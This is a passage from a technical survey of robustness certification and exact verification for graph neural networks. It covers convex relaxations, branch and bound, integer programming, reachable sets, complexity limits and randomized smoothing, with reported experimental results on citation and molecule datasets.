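The relaxation replaces the ReLU's curve between the input bounds $l$ and $u$ with a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains it. With bounds of −1 and 3, the ReLU maps an input of 0 to 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75. A unit whose bounds have the same sign needs no relaxation, because its output is either always its input $z$ or always 0. Tighter bounds therefore make some triangles smaller and others unnecessary.

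If the features may also take fractional values between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program. Its minimum is a lower bound on the worst-case margin.

Fractional features can lower this minimum, so the triangles are not the only source of looseness. Zügner and Günnemann state a theorem to the contrary, but it does not hold in general. One counterexample is an isolated paper with one possible word $x$ and two hidden units with inputs $x - \tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12 - x$, where the margin is the sum of their outputs minus $\tfrac14$. The margin is $\tfrac14$ whether the word is present or absent, even with the triangles in place. The linear program can set $x = \tfrac12$, which makes both outputs 0 and the margin $-\tfrac14$. The certificate is still valid, since extra freedom for the attacker can only lower the bound, but fractional features can also cause it to fail to certify a robust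 node.

### A certificate at the cost of a few forward passes

Solving a linear program for every node and every competing class is slow, so Zügner and Günnemann use the dual, a maximization problem in which every feasible solution gives a lower bound on the original program's minimum. A feasible solution therefore doesn't have to be optimal to rule out a competing class, as long as its value is positive.

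In effect, the dual replaces each uncertain ReLU with a straight line. If a higher output would help the predicted class, the line must lie below the ReLU, and $h \ge \alpha z$ holds for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If a higher output would hurt the predicted class, the method uses the top edge of the triangle. The margin is then at least a linear function of the features,

$$\text{margin}(\tilde X) \ \ge\ \kappa + \sum_{n,d}\theta_{nd}\tilde X_{nd},$$

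and a single backward pass through the network gives the coefficients. Now every flip lowers the bound by a fixed amount. The method takes the $q$ most damaging flips at each node, keeps the $Q$ most damaging of those, and subtracts their total from the value for the clean features. If the result is positive for every competing class, the prediction is robust.

Gradient ascent can tune the slopes, but the default $\alpha = u/(u-l)$ works nearly as well. Using the default instead of tuned slopes reduced the largest certifiable $Q$ by an average of 0.54 flips on Cora-ML, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed. With the default, certifying a node takes about as much computation as running the GCN on its neighbourhood once per class.

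The flips that the method subtracts are also a candidate attack. If applying them to the graph changes the label that the real GCN predicts, the node is provably not robust. Some nodes pass neither test and remain undecided. On the three citation graphs, these were never more than 30% of nodes at any budget.

### Certified shares before and after robust training

Zügner and Günnemann trained GCNs with 32 hidden units on 10% of the labels and set $q$ to 1% of the vocabulary, which is about 29 words on Cora-ML, about 37 on Citeseer and 5 on PubMed. At $Q = 12$, only the global budget therefore limits the attacker on Cora-ML and Citeseer.

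| Graph | Training | Certified at $Q = 12$ | Accuracy, unlabelled nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | ordinary | 17% | 67% |
| | robust cross-entropy | 58% | 69% |
| | hinge | 54% | 68% |
| | hinge, with unlabelled nodes | 76% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | ordinary | 54% | 83% |
| | robust cross-entropy | 77% | 83% |
| | hinge | 74% | 83% |
| | hinge, with unlabelled nodes | 91% | 83% |
| PubMed | ordinary | 15% | 86% |
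| | robust cross-entropy | 62% | 84% |
| | hinge | 62% | 85% |
| | hinge, with unlabelled nodes | 63% | 86% |

The low shares of nodes certified under ordinary training mostly reflect real weakness. At $Q = 12$, the method found working attacks on two thirds of Citeseer's nodes and a quarter of Cora-ML's. On Cora-ML, almost all the nodes that withstood 50 or more flips had neighbourhoods in which the GCN assigned at least 80% of the papers to the same class. Nodes of medium degree were the most robust, because an attacker can edit more text when a paper has many neighbours, and each neighbour has a large weight when the paper has few.

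The two basic robust objectives work as they do for π-PPNP, with the dual bound in place of the exact margin. The last variant adds unlabelled nodes, which make up 90% of the graph. It protects the class the model currently predicts for each of them, but requires a smaller worst-case margin, equivalent to 60% confidence rather than the 90% required for labelled nodes. Since some of these predictions are wrong, Zügner and Günnemann did not want to make the model very confident in them.

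Training against the bound made some nodes with a known successful attack provably robust, so it did more than tighten the relaxation, which can raise the certified share by itself. Accuracy on unlabelled nodes barely changed, though accuracy on PubMed's labelled nodes fell from 99% to 90%. Training for a larger budget also reduced accuracy on unlabelled nodes only slightly. On Citeseer, it fell from 68% to 66% when the training budget rose from 12 to 48.

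*Graph convolutional network robustness verification algorithm* (2024), for example, still uses convex relaxation with a dual to certify robustness to feature changes. Each of these certificates covers one node at a time, but later methods combine them into a bound on how many predictions stay the same under a single attack.

### Why edges are harder

*Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) gives a certificate of robustness to the removal of at most $q$ edges per node and $Q$ in total. Like other deletion certificates, it is meant to protect against an attacker who has already inserted edges into the graph that the model receives. It does not cover an attacker who adds further edges to that graph, although the paper's title refers to structure perturbations in general. Günnemann's later survey chapter, *Graph Neural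 Networks*, also describes it as a certificate for edge deletions.

The ReLU needs the same triangles as before, and three new difficulties arise. First, the adjacency matrix is binary. Allowing fractional edges would be the obvious remedy, but degree normalization spoils it. Take two linked papers $i$ and $j$ that each have degree 3. With self-loops both degrees are 4, so

$$\hat A_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4 \cdot 4}} = \frac14 .$$

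Half an edge between them would reduce both degrees to 3.5 and give a weight of $0.5/3.5 = 1/7$ rather than $1/8$. Deleting some other edge of $i$ would raise the weight to $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29$. The entries of $\hat A$ are therefore nonlinear functions of the entries of $A$, and an optimization problem with these functions as constraints is non-convex.

The third difficulty is in the second layer. The first layer multiplies $\hat A$ by $XW^{(0)}$, which is known. The second layer multiplies $\hat A$ by $H$, which depends on $\hat A$, so the program contains products of unknowns.

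### Optimizing the normalized matrix directly

Zügner and Günnemann avoid the curved functions by leaving $A$ out of the program. They treat the entries of $\hat A$ as the unknowns and work out which values the budget permits. If $i$ and $j$ may each lose one edge, the weight between them has four possible values:

| Edges removed | $\hat A_{ij}$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0.250 |
| the edge $i$–$j$ | 0 |
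| another edge at one of the two papers | 0.289 |
| another edge at each paper | 0.333 |

The weight is therefore either 0 or between $1/4$ and $1/3$. A linear program cannot express this gap, so the relaxation allows every value from 0 to $1/3$. In general, the constraint on a single entry is

$$0 \le \hat A_{ij} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{(\tilde d_i - q)(\tilde d_j - q)}},$$

where $\tilde d_i$ is the degree including the self-loop. The lower end is 0 because the attacker may have inserted this very edge. Pairs without an edge keep a weight of 0, because no removal can link them.

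Constraints on single entries alone would be far too loose. Suppose that $i$'s three neighbours all have degree 3 and no links among themselves. Each of the three weights can drop to 0 individually, so these constraints would allow all three to be 0 at once, as if $i$ had lost every edge. But $i$ can lose only one edge, and the other two weights are then at least 0.289 each. The three weights therefore sum to at least 0.577 in every allowed graph, and a constraint on the row can enforce this. The global budget links the rows in a similar way. With $Q = 1$, for example, the weight between $i$ and $j$ cannot reach $1/3$, because that takes two deletions. Zügner and Günnemann derive constraints on single entries, on rows and on the whole matrix. Some matrices that satisfy them still correspond to no graph, so the minimum remains a lower bound.

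These constraints are specific to the GCN's normalization. Günnemann points out that certificates built on a model's internal structure cover only some existing GNNs, and that any new architecture will probably need a new technique.

### Branch and bound on the products

Apart from a constant, the margin of target $t$ between classes $y$ and $c$ is now

$$\sum_u \hat A_{tu} \sum_j H_{uj}\big(W^{(1)}_{jy} - W^{(1)}_{jc}\big).$$

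This function is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the weights $\hat A_{tu}$ when the hidden values are fixed, and vice versa. Deleting an edge changes both the weights and the hidden values, so they cannot vary independently, and the problem is a jointly constrained bilinear program.

The standard way to relax it is the reformulation-linearization technique, which Bojchevski and Günnemann also used for their global budget. It replaces each product $p = ah$ with a new variable. If $a$ lies between 0 and $\bar a$, and $h$ between 0 and $\bar h$, the new variable must satisfy

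$$p \ge 0, \qquad p \ge \bar a h + \bar h a - \bar a \bar h, \qquad p \le \bar a h, \qquad p \le \bar h a .$$

The product of $a = 1/6$ and $h = 3/2$ is $1/4$, but with $\bar a = 1/3$ and $\bar h = 3$ these inequalities allow any value from 0 to $1/2$. A target's margin contains one such product for every pair of neighbour and hidden unit, and the errors add up.

Branch and bound reduces the errors by dividing the problem. If $a$ must be either below or above $1/6$, each half has its own, tighter inequalities, and the largest possible error falls from $1/4$ to $1/8$. The algorithm repeats four steps:

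1. Solve the linear relaxation on each part, which gives a lower bound for that part. The smallest of these is a lower bound for the whole program.
2. Compute the true products at the solutions found. The lowest resulting margin is an upper bound on the program's minimum.
3. If the lower bound is above zero, certify the node. If the upper bound is below zero, stop without a decision.
4. Otherwise, split a part whose lower bound is still negative and go back to step 1.

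Finding the exact minimum could take infinitely many iterations, but a certificate depends only on the minimum's sign, and about 80% of the runs on Cora-ML stopped within 50 iterations. Zügner and Günnemann designed their own version of branch and bound for this problem, which converged faster and gave tighter bounds than the standard version.

A negative upper bound does not prove that the node is vulnerable. Splitting removes only the error from the products, so the triangle relaxations remain, and the matrix that gives the negative margin may not correspond to any graph. Branch and bound can make a relaxation complete, as *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* notes, but only if it resolves every relaxed choice. Exact verifiers, such as the mixed-integer method of Hojny and colleagues, are designed to do this.

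### What the edge certificate found

The experiments used three pairs of local and global budgets, $(q, Q) = (1,1)$, $(3,5)$ and $(5,10)$. Branch and bound certified up to twice as many nodes as the standard linear relaxation.

Zügner and Günnemann found that for up to 11% of nodes, changing a single edge can alter the predicted label. The worst edge can differ from node to node, so one deletion would not necessarily change all of these labels. The result also fits the earlier evidence that deletions are the milder threat.

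Training improved certified robustness to edge changes less than it had for feature changes. Zügner and Günnemann compared ordinary training, adversarial training and their 2019 robust training on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from graphs that an attack has altered, did not appear to increase the share of nodes certified. Only the 2019 method consistently increased it, although that method protects against changed words, not changed edges. Perhaps a network that reacts less to any one word also depends less on which neighbours supply the words. None of the three methods trains on the bilinear bound.

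Adversarial training may defend against edge changes better than earlier results suggest. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) agree that it had not stood out as a defence, but they attribute this to theoretical and practical limitations of earlier work, which they try to overcome.

### Certificates for whole graphs

In graph classification, every node contributes to a single prediction, so a certificate cannot discard the nodes outside a small neighbourhood. Jin, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks*, certified such models against both added and deleted edges, with local and global budgets. They made the problem manageable by choosing a simpler GCN. It has one graph layer, whose outputs the model averages over all nodes and passes to a linear classifier. The layer divides each node's sum by that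 node's own degree, so the weights in row $i$ of the normalized matrix depend only on row $i$ of $A$. The margin is then a sum of separate contributions,

$$F(A) = \sum_i f_i(A_i),$$

where $A_i$ is row $i$.

If edges are directed, this can be minimized exactly. For each node, the method first computes the lowest contribution that the attacker can achieve with zero, one, two or more changes in that node's row. Dynamic programming then divides the global budget among the nodes. Suppose three nodes have these lowest contributions and the attacker has two changes in total:

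| Node | No change | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The clean margin is 1.00. The best single change is at node 1, but an attacker who starts there can get the margin no lower than 0.60 with the second change. Making both changes at node 2 lowers it to 0.50. Dynamic programming finds this attack by going through the nodes in order and recording the lowest total for each number of changes made so far. With a single layer, the rows do not interact, unlike in the PageRank problem.

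Undirected edges couple the rows of the adjacency matrix, since each edge appears in two rows. Jin and colleagues handle this with Lagrange multipliers, adding the differences between $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$, each weighted by a multiplier, to the objective. These terms are zero for a symmetric matrix, so the minimum of the new objective over all adjacency matrices, symmetric or not, is at most the original minimum over symmetric ones. Any choice of multipliers therefore gives a valid lower bound, and the method adjusts them to raise it.

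With a ReLU, finding the lowest contribution of a row requires trying every combination of changes in that row. Jin and colleagues therefore apply the triangle relaxation and then take the convex envelope of each contribution, which is the highest convex function that never exceeds it. They optimize the result with conditional gradients, a method that repeatedly steps toward corners of the allowed set. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* warns that this optimization may be numerically unstable and notes that the published code uses a different solver.

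Jin and colleagues also built an attack, which gives an upper bound on the margin. They tested mainly on Enzymes, a set of 600 graphs in six classes with a median of 32 nodes, under global budgets of 1 to 20 edges. After robust training, almost every graph was provably robust or provably vulnerable if the model had no ReLU, and fewer than 20% of graphs remained undecided if it had one. Computing time grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. With a ReLU, a graph from Enzymes took one second per class, and one from DD, where the median graph has 284 nodes, took 28 seconds.

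The models were weak classifiers. With average pooling, the ReLU version labelled about 32% of the Enzymes graphs correctly. On PROTEINS, which has two classes, the ordinarily trained model without a ReLU had an accuracy of 64% and was certifiably robust on every graph at every budget. A perfect certified ratio like this may only mean that the model gives nearly every graph the same label.

In *Certifying Robust Graph Classification under Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Threats*, Jin, Yu and Zhang object to budgets that count edges, because renumbering a graph's nodes can change many entries of its adjacency matrix while the graph stays the same. They instead measure perturbations with a discrepancy designed for comparing graph structures. However, *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* shows that if a GNN's output does not depend on the numbering, a proof for a given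 number of edge changes also holds for every renumbering of the changed graphs. For such GNNs, the older certificates therefore already cover more graphs than their edge budgets include.

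## Exact verification with integer programming, satisfiability and reachable sets

The relaxations for GCNs leave some nodes undecided. An exact verifier, one that is both sound and complete, settles every node if it has enough time. The exact verifiers in this section work on GraphSAGE, a GNN whose layers compute

$$h_v' = \max\Big(W_1 h_v + W_2\,\text{aggr}\{h_u : u \text{ is a neighbour of } v\} + b,\ 0\Big),$$

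where "aggr" is the sum, maximum or mean of the neighbours' vectors. With the sum, an edge simply adds a neighbour's vector, whatever the degrees of the two nodes. The degree normalization that made the GCN's constraints so awkward is gone.

### Writing the network as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Hojny and colleagues express a trained network in this form. The weights are constants, the unknowns are the edges and hidden values, and the objective is the margin between the predicted class and a rival class.

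Take a node $t$ with two neighbours, $a$ and $b$, and an attacker who may delete one edge anywhere in the graph. The variable $A_a$ is 1 if the edge from $a$ stays and 0 if it goes, and $A_b$ does the same for $b$. The hidden values $x_a$ and $x_b$ from the layer below are both 2 in the original graph. The attacker may also delete edges further back, so suppose that each can lie anywhere between 1 and 3. The last layer computes

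$$z = m_a + m_b - 0.5, \qquad h = \max(z, 0),$$

where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the messages from the two neighbours. The predicted class scores $h$ and its only rival always scores 0.4.

The message $m_a$ is the product $A_a x_a$, which is not linear. Four inequalities replace it:

$$m_a \ge A_a, \quad m_a \le 3A_a, \quad m_a \le x_a - (1 - A_a), \quad m_a \ge x_a - 3(1 - A_a).$$

If $A_a = 0$, the first two inequalities force the message to be 0. If $A_a = 1$, the last two force it to equal $x_a$. The same inequalities relaxed the products in the GCN's bilinear program, but here they are exact because each edge variable is either 0 or 1.

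The ReLU needs a yes-or-no variable $s$ for whether the unit is on. If $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, the constraints are

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le z - l(1-s), \qquad h \le us.$$

With a whole-number $s$, the constraints allow only the two straight pieces of the ReLU, whereas a fractional $s$ would allow the whole triangle of the convex relaxation. Another constraint allows at most one deletion.

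The solver uses branch and bound, as for the bilinear program, but splits on the yes-or-no variables and lets only the undecided ones be fractional. Hojny and colleagues stop the search as soon as the bound is positive or the solver finds an allowed graph with a negative margin. The search eventually reaches an answer because nothing is relaxed once every yes-or-no variable has a value.

### Tighter bounds from the graph's topology

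How long this takes depends heavily on $l$ and $u$. In the example, each message lies between 0 and 3, so a simple calculation puts $z$ between −0.5 and 5.5, which means the ReLU could be on or off. But the attacker can delete only one edge, so at least one message of 1 or more always arrives, and $z$ is at least 0.5. The ReLU is therefore always on, and $s$ is unnecessary. The margin is at least 0.1, which certifies $t$ before any search.

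Hojny and colleagues call this static bounds tightening. It starts from a node's original neighbours, calculates how far each addition or deletion could lower a hidden unit's input, and applies the changes that lower it most, up to the local budget. A more aggressive version recomputes the bounds throughout the search, using the edges fixed so far and the remaining budget. In their six-node example, the static version narrows a range from [−9, 9] to [−4, 9]. After the search has fixed four edges, the aggressive version narrows it to [−1, 4].

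They tested graph classifiers with three layers and 16 hidden units per layer on Enzymes and on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules with 18 atoms on average. The attacker could add and delete edges, up to a limit set between 1% and 10% of the graph's edge count. With the open-source solver SCIP, static tightening cut the average time per problem from 606 to 231 seconds on Enzymes and from 680 to 196 on MUTAG. SCIP also solved 266 more problems within the two-hour limit. The aggressive version was slightly slower overall but cut the average from 336 to 238 seconds on the 44 MUTAG problems where the prediction was robust.

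These guarantees are narrower than they appear from the global budgets. In the main experiments, the attacker could only change edges between nodes whose degree was within one of the graph's maximum, because the local budget was zero for all other nodes. The verifier also checked only one rival class, so a "robust" verdict on Enzymes leaves four other rival classes unchecked.

The verifier solved every node of the citation graphs Cora and CiteSeer in a fraction of a second for a network with two layers and 32 hidden units, under a global budget of ten deletions and a local budget of five.

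### Encoding one layer at a time

The receptive field grows quickly with the number of layers, and so does the program. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* presents GNNev, a verifier that builds the program backwards from the output. It first encodes only the last layer and lets that layer's inputs take any values within their bounds. If no attack exists under this relaxation, the node is robust and the earlier layers need not be encoded. Otherwise, GNNev adds the preceding layer and solves again, reusing the solver's earlier results. A solution counts as a real attack only when all the layers are encoded.

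GNNev was also the first exact verifier for maximum and mean aggregation, each of which needs its own way of computing bounds. Suppose a node has one fixed neighbour with a value in $[0, 1]$ and two removable neighbours with values in $[2, 3]$ and $[3, 5]$. The attacker could also add neighbours with values in $[-3, 4]$ and $[-2, 2]$, but has a budget of one change. The mean lies between −1.67 and 3.33 if the budget is ignored, and between 0.5 and 3.25 if it is included.

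On networks with three layers of sum aggregation and a budget of two deletions, GNNev solved every node of Cora within 40 seconds and every node of CiteSeer within 120. SCIP-MPNN, the verifier by Hojny and colleagues, failed to solve five CiteSeer nodes within 300 seconds. Verification with maximum aggregation became noticeably slower at budgets of five or more. GNNev can handle additions, but only from a small sample of candidate edges for each node, because its running time rises quickly with the number of edges the attacker may switch.

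In GNNev's experiments on Amazon fraud detection with mean aggregation, changing only one feature, the length of a username, within a range of 1 to 10 could alter the prediction for 29.1% of the tested accounts.

### Two quick checks instead of a solver

Whether an attack exists is a satisfiability question: is there an allowed graph on which the predicted class loses? General-purpose solvers can answer it, but they do not know that their constraints describe a GNN. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, replaced the solver with a search of their own, called Roblight. Every edge that the attacker may change starts out as "unknown", and the search applies two checks:

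1. Give every unknown edge its original status and run the GNN on that graph. If the predicted class loses, this is an attack.
2. Compute lower and upper bounds on all scores, layer by layer, with the unknown edges free to be present or absent. If the lower bound of the predicted class is at least the upper bound of every rival, no attack exists in this part of the search.

If neither check gives an answer, Roblight picks an unknown edge and searches both the case where the edge changes, which uses one unit of budget, and the case where it keeps its original status.

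In the example with $a$ and $b$, the first check finds a score of 3.5 against 0.4 on the original graph, so it has not found an attack. The second check ignores the budget and puts the score between 0 and 5.5, which is inconclusive. Roblight then splits on whether the edge from $a$ is deleted. Deleting it uses up the budget and leaves only one graph, where $t$ scores 1.5 and keeps its class. If the edge stays, $m_a$ is at least 1, so the score is at least 0.5 and the second check succeeds. Roblight has therefore proved $t$ robust in three rounds of checks.

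Each check takes polynomial time, but with $F$ unknown edges the search may need almost $2^{F+1}$ rounds. Lu and colleagues found that for sum aggregation on Cora with a budget of ten, the exponent averaged 29% of its maximum, $F+1$. At that rate, 40 unknown edges would take about 3,800 rounds instead of two trillion.

They compared the three verifiers on four-layer networks, one layer more than earlier tools had handled reliably. The node classifiers for citation networks had 32 hidden units per layer, and the attacker could delete up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 edges. The graph classifiers had 16 hidden units per layer, and the attacker could make up to five edge additions and deletions. The time limit was 300 seconds per node and 600 seconds per graph. The table gives the number of problems solved and the average time for those problems.

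| Test | Problems | Roblight | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum, one rival class | 10,832 | 10,812 (0.36 s) | 7,509 (27 s) | 8,912 (54 s) |
| Cora, sum, all rivals | 10,832 | 10,826 (0.22 s) | 8,122 (23 s) | – |
| Cora, maximum, all rivals | 10,832 | 10,813 (0.36 s) | 7,092 (94 s) | – |
| Cora, mean, all rivals | 10,832 | 10,832 (0.11 s) | 7,473 (24 s) | – |
| CiteSeer, sum, all rivals | 13,248 | 13,228 (0.13 s) | 12,367 (15 s) | – |
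| MUTAG, sum, one rival class | 1,128 | 1,128 (0.14 s) | – | 478 (129 s) |
| Enzymes, sum, one rival class | 3,600 | 3,385 (16 s) | – | 672 (114 s) |

Since the averages leave out unsolved problems, they understate Roblight's lead. Much of its speed comes from using the structure of the network. It splits first on edges near the target, and after each split it recomputes only the hidden values that the edge can affect. Without these and its other optimizations, Roblight took 5.1 seconds instead of 0.002 on a set of easy Cora problems. Budget-aware bounds, which helped SCIP a lot, made almost no difference to Roblight, perhaps because its search already tracks the budget.

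Roblight can also find a node's exact radius, which according to Lu and colleagues no earlier tool could do. For sum aggregation on Cora, it determined the radius of all but 17 of the 2,708 nodes within 600 seconds each:

| Exact radius (deletions) | Nodes |
|---|---|
| no set of deletions changes the label | 1,447 |
| 0 | 580 |
| 1 | 349 |
| 2 | 172 |
| 3 | 94 |
| 4 or more | 49 |

For 21% of the nodes, deleting one edge can therefore change the label. Another 53% keep their label whatever the attacker deletes, but papers in this version of Cora have only two incoming edges on average, so there is often little to delete. Of the nodes whose label can change, three quarters have a radius of 0 or 1. Because the method is exact, these small radii are a property of the network rather than the result of a loose bound.

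The graph classifiers were much more fragile. When additions were allowed and every rival class was checked, the prediction was robust in only 58 of the 1,128 MUTAG problems and 160 of the 3,556 solved Enzymes problems.

In practice, even "exact" verification can give wrong answers, because solvers such as SCIP and Gurobi calculate with rounded numbers and small tolerances. The two solvers sometimes disagree, and Hojny and colleagues excluded the problems on which this happened, which reduced the MUTAG set from 1,880 to 1,589. Lu and colleagues did not use the Gurobi version of SCIP-MPNN because it can report that a feasible problem has no solution, which could make a vulnerable prediction appear robust. One possible remedy in integer programming is for the solver to produce a record of its steps that a separate program can check. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental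 Constraint Solving* points out that Roblight offers no such record.

### Pushing a set of graphs through the network

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every output the network could produce under the allowed changes to the graph. If the predicted class has the highest score everywhere in that set, the prediction is robust. The set usually also contains outputs the network cannot produce, so these methods are sound but incomplete.

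The simplest sets are intervals, but intervals forget where values came from. Let $e$ be an uncertain edge weight between 0 and 1, and suppose one message has weight $e$ and another $1 - e$. The two weights always sum to 1, but interval arithmetic allows any sum from 0 to 2. Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024), in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, avoid this with polynomial zonotopes, sets of the form

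$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_i \Big(\prod_k \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big) g_i + \sum_j \beta_j g'_j \ :\ \alpha_k, \beta_j \in [-1, 1] \Big\}.$$

Here $c$ is the centre, the vectors $g_i$ and $g'_j$ are called generators, and the exponents $E_{ki}$ are whole numbers. Each uncertain edge has its own factor $\alpha_k$ and the weight $e = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\alpha_k$. The weights in the example are then $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\alpha_k$ and $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\alpha_k$, which sum to exactly 1.

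Products of polynomials are polynomials, so the method can multiply uncertain edge weights by hidden values that depend on the same edges without losing precision. The bilinear program required a relaxation for this step. The method also keeps the standard GCN normalization, replacing the curve $1/\sqrt{d}$ with a polynomial and a bound on the error. For example, if a node's degree may lie between 2 and 4, a straight line between the end points differs from the curve by at most 0.027. The other sources of looseness are the activation functions and the fractional edge weights.

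Ladner and colleagues handle uncertain edges and uncertain node features together, over several layers. Their guarantee covers every combination of the uncertain edges, with no budget on changes. The computation is polynomial in the number of uncertain edges $h$ but exponential in depth, since the number of generators can grow as $h^{3k}$ for $k$ graph layers. Ignoring constants, the bound for two layers, $h^6$, is smaller than the number of possible graphs, $2^h$, only when there are about 30 or more uncertain edges. With fewer uncertain edges and fixed features, it may be faster to run the GNN on every graph. The method can merge generators to save time, but this makes the computed reachable set larger.

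Two other reachable-set methods do not cover changes to the graph's structure. In *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024) consider only flips of binary node features, with a local and a global limit. They bound each hidden value from above and below by linear functions of earlier values, which keeps more of the dependencies than intervals do. The resulting polyhedra give lower and upper bounds on the share of robust nodes. They report tighter bounds and shorter run times than earlier feature certificates on three node-classification datasets.

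*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) introduced GraphStar sets, which represent uncertain node and edge features on a fixed graph. An edge feature is a number attached to an edge, such as the conductance of a power line. The guarantee covers a line whose conductance is slightly off, but not one that fails and drops out of the grid. A GraphStar set consists of a centre plus generators whose coefficients satisfy linear constraints. Linear steps are exact, but each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative requires a relaxation and two linear programs.

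The main test was whether predicted voltages on grids with 24, 39 and 118 nodes stay within safe limits. The networks had three layers, 32 hidden units and sum aggregation. On the largest grid, verifying the power-flow model took 1.3 seconds per graph when power inputs varied by 0.001% and 17 seconds when they varied by 1%. The verified share fell from 91.9% to 76.8%. Letting the line parameters also vary by 1% lowered the share by at most 0.2 percentage points on any grid.

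Tumlin and colleagues also compared GraphStar with CORA, the toolbox that contains the polynomial zonotope method, on three-layer GCNs with uncertain node features. At a perturbation of 0.005, GraphStar verified 45 of 81 Enzymes graphs in 8 seconds each, and CORA verified 37 in 0.16 seconds each. At 0.02, neither verified any. GraphStar's guarantee may be weaker than the paper's definition of robustness, which allows independent changes at every node. The paper describes a set with only one coefficient per feature, which changes that feature at all nodes together. If the software follows this description, its guarantee does not cover an attacker who raises a feature at one node and lowers it at another.

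The verifiers therefore differ in what they allow to change:

| Verifier | Edges added or deleted | Features changed | Aggregation | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP-MPNN | yes | possible in principle, untested | sum | yes |
| GNNev | yes, from a chosen set | node | sum, maximum, mean | yes |
| Roblight | yes | none | sum, maximum, mean | yes |
| Polynomial zonotopes | yes, without a budget | node | GCN | no |
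| Polyhedra | no | node (binary) | GCN | no |
| GraphStar | no | node and edge | GCN, sum | no |

### What no verifier can do

Exact verification is hard even for tiny networks. Lu and colleagues show this with the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a given target. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11, a node $v$ is given three neighbours with values 3, 5 and 8, joined by deletable edges, and a fourth with value −11, joined by a fixed edge. A two-layer GNN can add up the neighbours' values at $v$, compute the absolute value of the sum using $|x| = \max(x,0) + \max(-x,0)$, and compare it with $\tfrac12$. On the original graph the sum is 5. The label changes only if the attacker brings the sum to exactly 0. Deleting the edge to the neighbour with value 5 does this, since 3 + 8 = 11.

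An efficient robustness test would therefore give an efficient algorithm for subset-sum, which is NP-complete. Proving robustness is coNP-complete, even for one fixed network with sum or mean aggregation, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every graph unless P = NP.

The problem is at least decidable, because a budget on a given graph allows only finitely many edge changes, and a program could in principle try them all. This argument does not apply to questions about all possible graphs. In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2023) proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a graph classifier produces a specified kind of output on some input graph, if graphs may be arbitrarily large and node features are expressive enough. They also showed that robustness is decidable for node classifiers if the input graphs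 have bounded degree. Other questions about all graphs become decidable for simpler networks. Benedikt and colleagues proved that some of these are PSPACE-complete, and so believed to be harder than any problem in NP, when features are binary, weights are rational and the activation function is a capped ReLU.

In practice, network size is the tighter limit on exact verification. Lu and colleagues knew of no tool with published exact results for networks larger than four layers of 32 hidden units. Sampling methods scale further because they use only the network's outputs, but they certify a smoothed version of the model instead of the original.

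## Randomized smoothing with separate flip rates for edges and non-edges

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It runs a GNN on many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a majority vote of the predictions. The original model $f$ is the base classifier, and the vote is the smoothed classifier

$$g(G) = \arg\max_y\ \Pr\big[f(\phi(G)) = y\big],$$

where $\phi(G)$ is a random copy of the graph $G$ with some edges missing and some new ones added. In node classification, $f$ stands for the prediction at one target node. The certificate depends only on how the votes divide, so $f$ can be a GCN, a graph attention network or any other model. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to use $g$, because the proof does not cover $f$ itself.

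The method works because random noise sometimes makes the same changes as an attacker. If the attacker deletes an edge, that edge was already missing from many of the noisy copies, and the votes on those copies stay the same. The more the noisy copies of the clean graph overlap with those of the attacked graph, the less the vote can shift.

### The worst classifier that fits the votes

Suppose class $y$ gets a share $p$ of the votes on the clean graph $G$. To find out how low its share could fall on an attacked graph $\tilde G$, we take the minimum over every classifier $h$ that gives $y$ the same share on $G$:

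$$\rho(G, \tilde G) = \min_{h:\ \Pr[h(\phi(G)) = y]\, =\, p}\ \Pr\big[h(\phi(\tilde G)) = y\big].$$

The real base classifier is one of these, so its share on $\tilde G$ is at least $\rho$. If $\rho > \tfrac12$ for every graph in the threat model, $y$ keeps its majority, so the prediction cannot change.

A minimum over all possible classifiers sounds hopeless to compute, but Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, showed how to find it for discrete data. The solution comes from the theory of hypothesis tests. For each possible noisy copy $Z$, take the likelihood ratio

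$$\frac{\Pr[\phi(G) = Z]}{\Pr[\phi(\tilde G) = Z]}.$$

A copy with a high ratio is much more likely to come from the clean graph $G$ than from the attacked graph $\tilde G$. The worst classifier predicts $y$ on the copies with the highest ratios, until these make up the share $p$ under $G$, and another class on the rest. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical tests, no other classifier with the same share on $G$ predicts $y$ less often on $\tilde G$.

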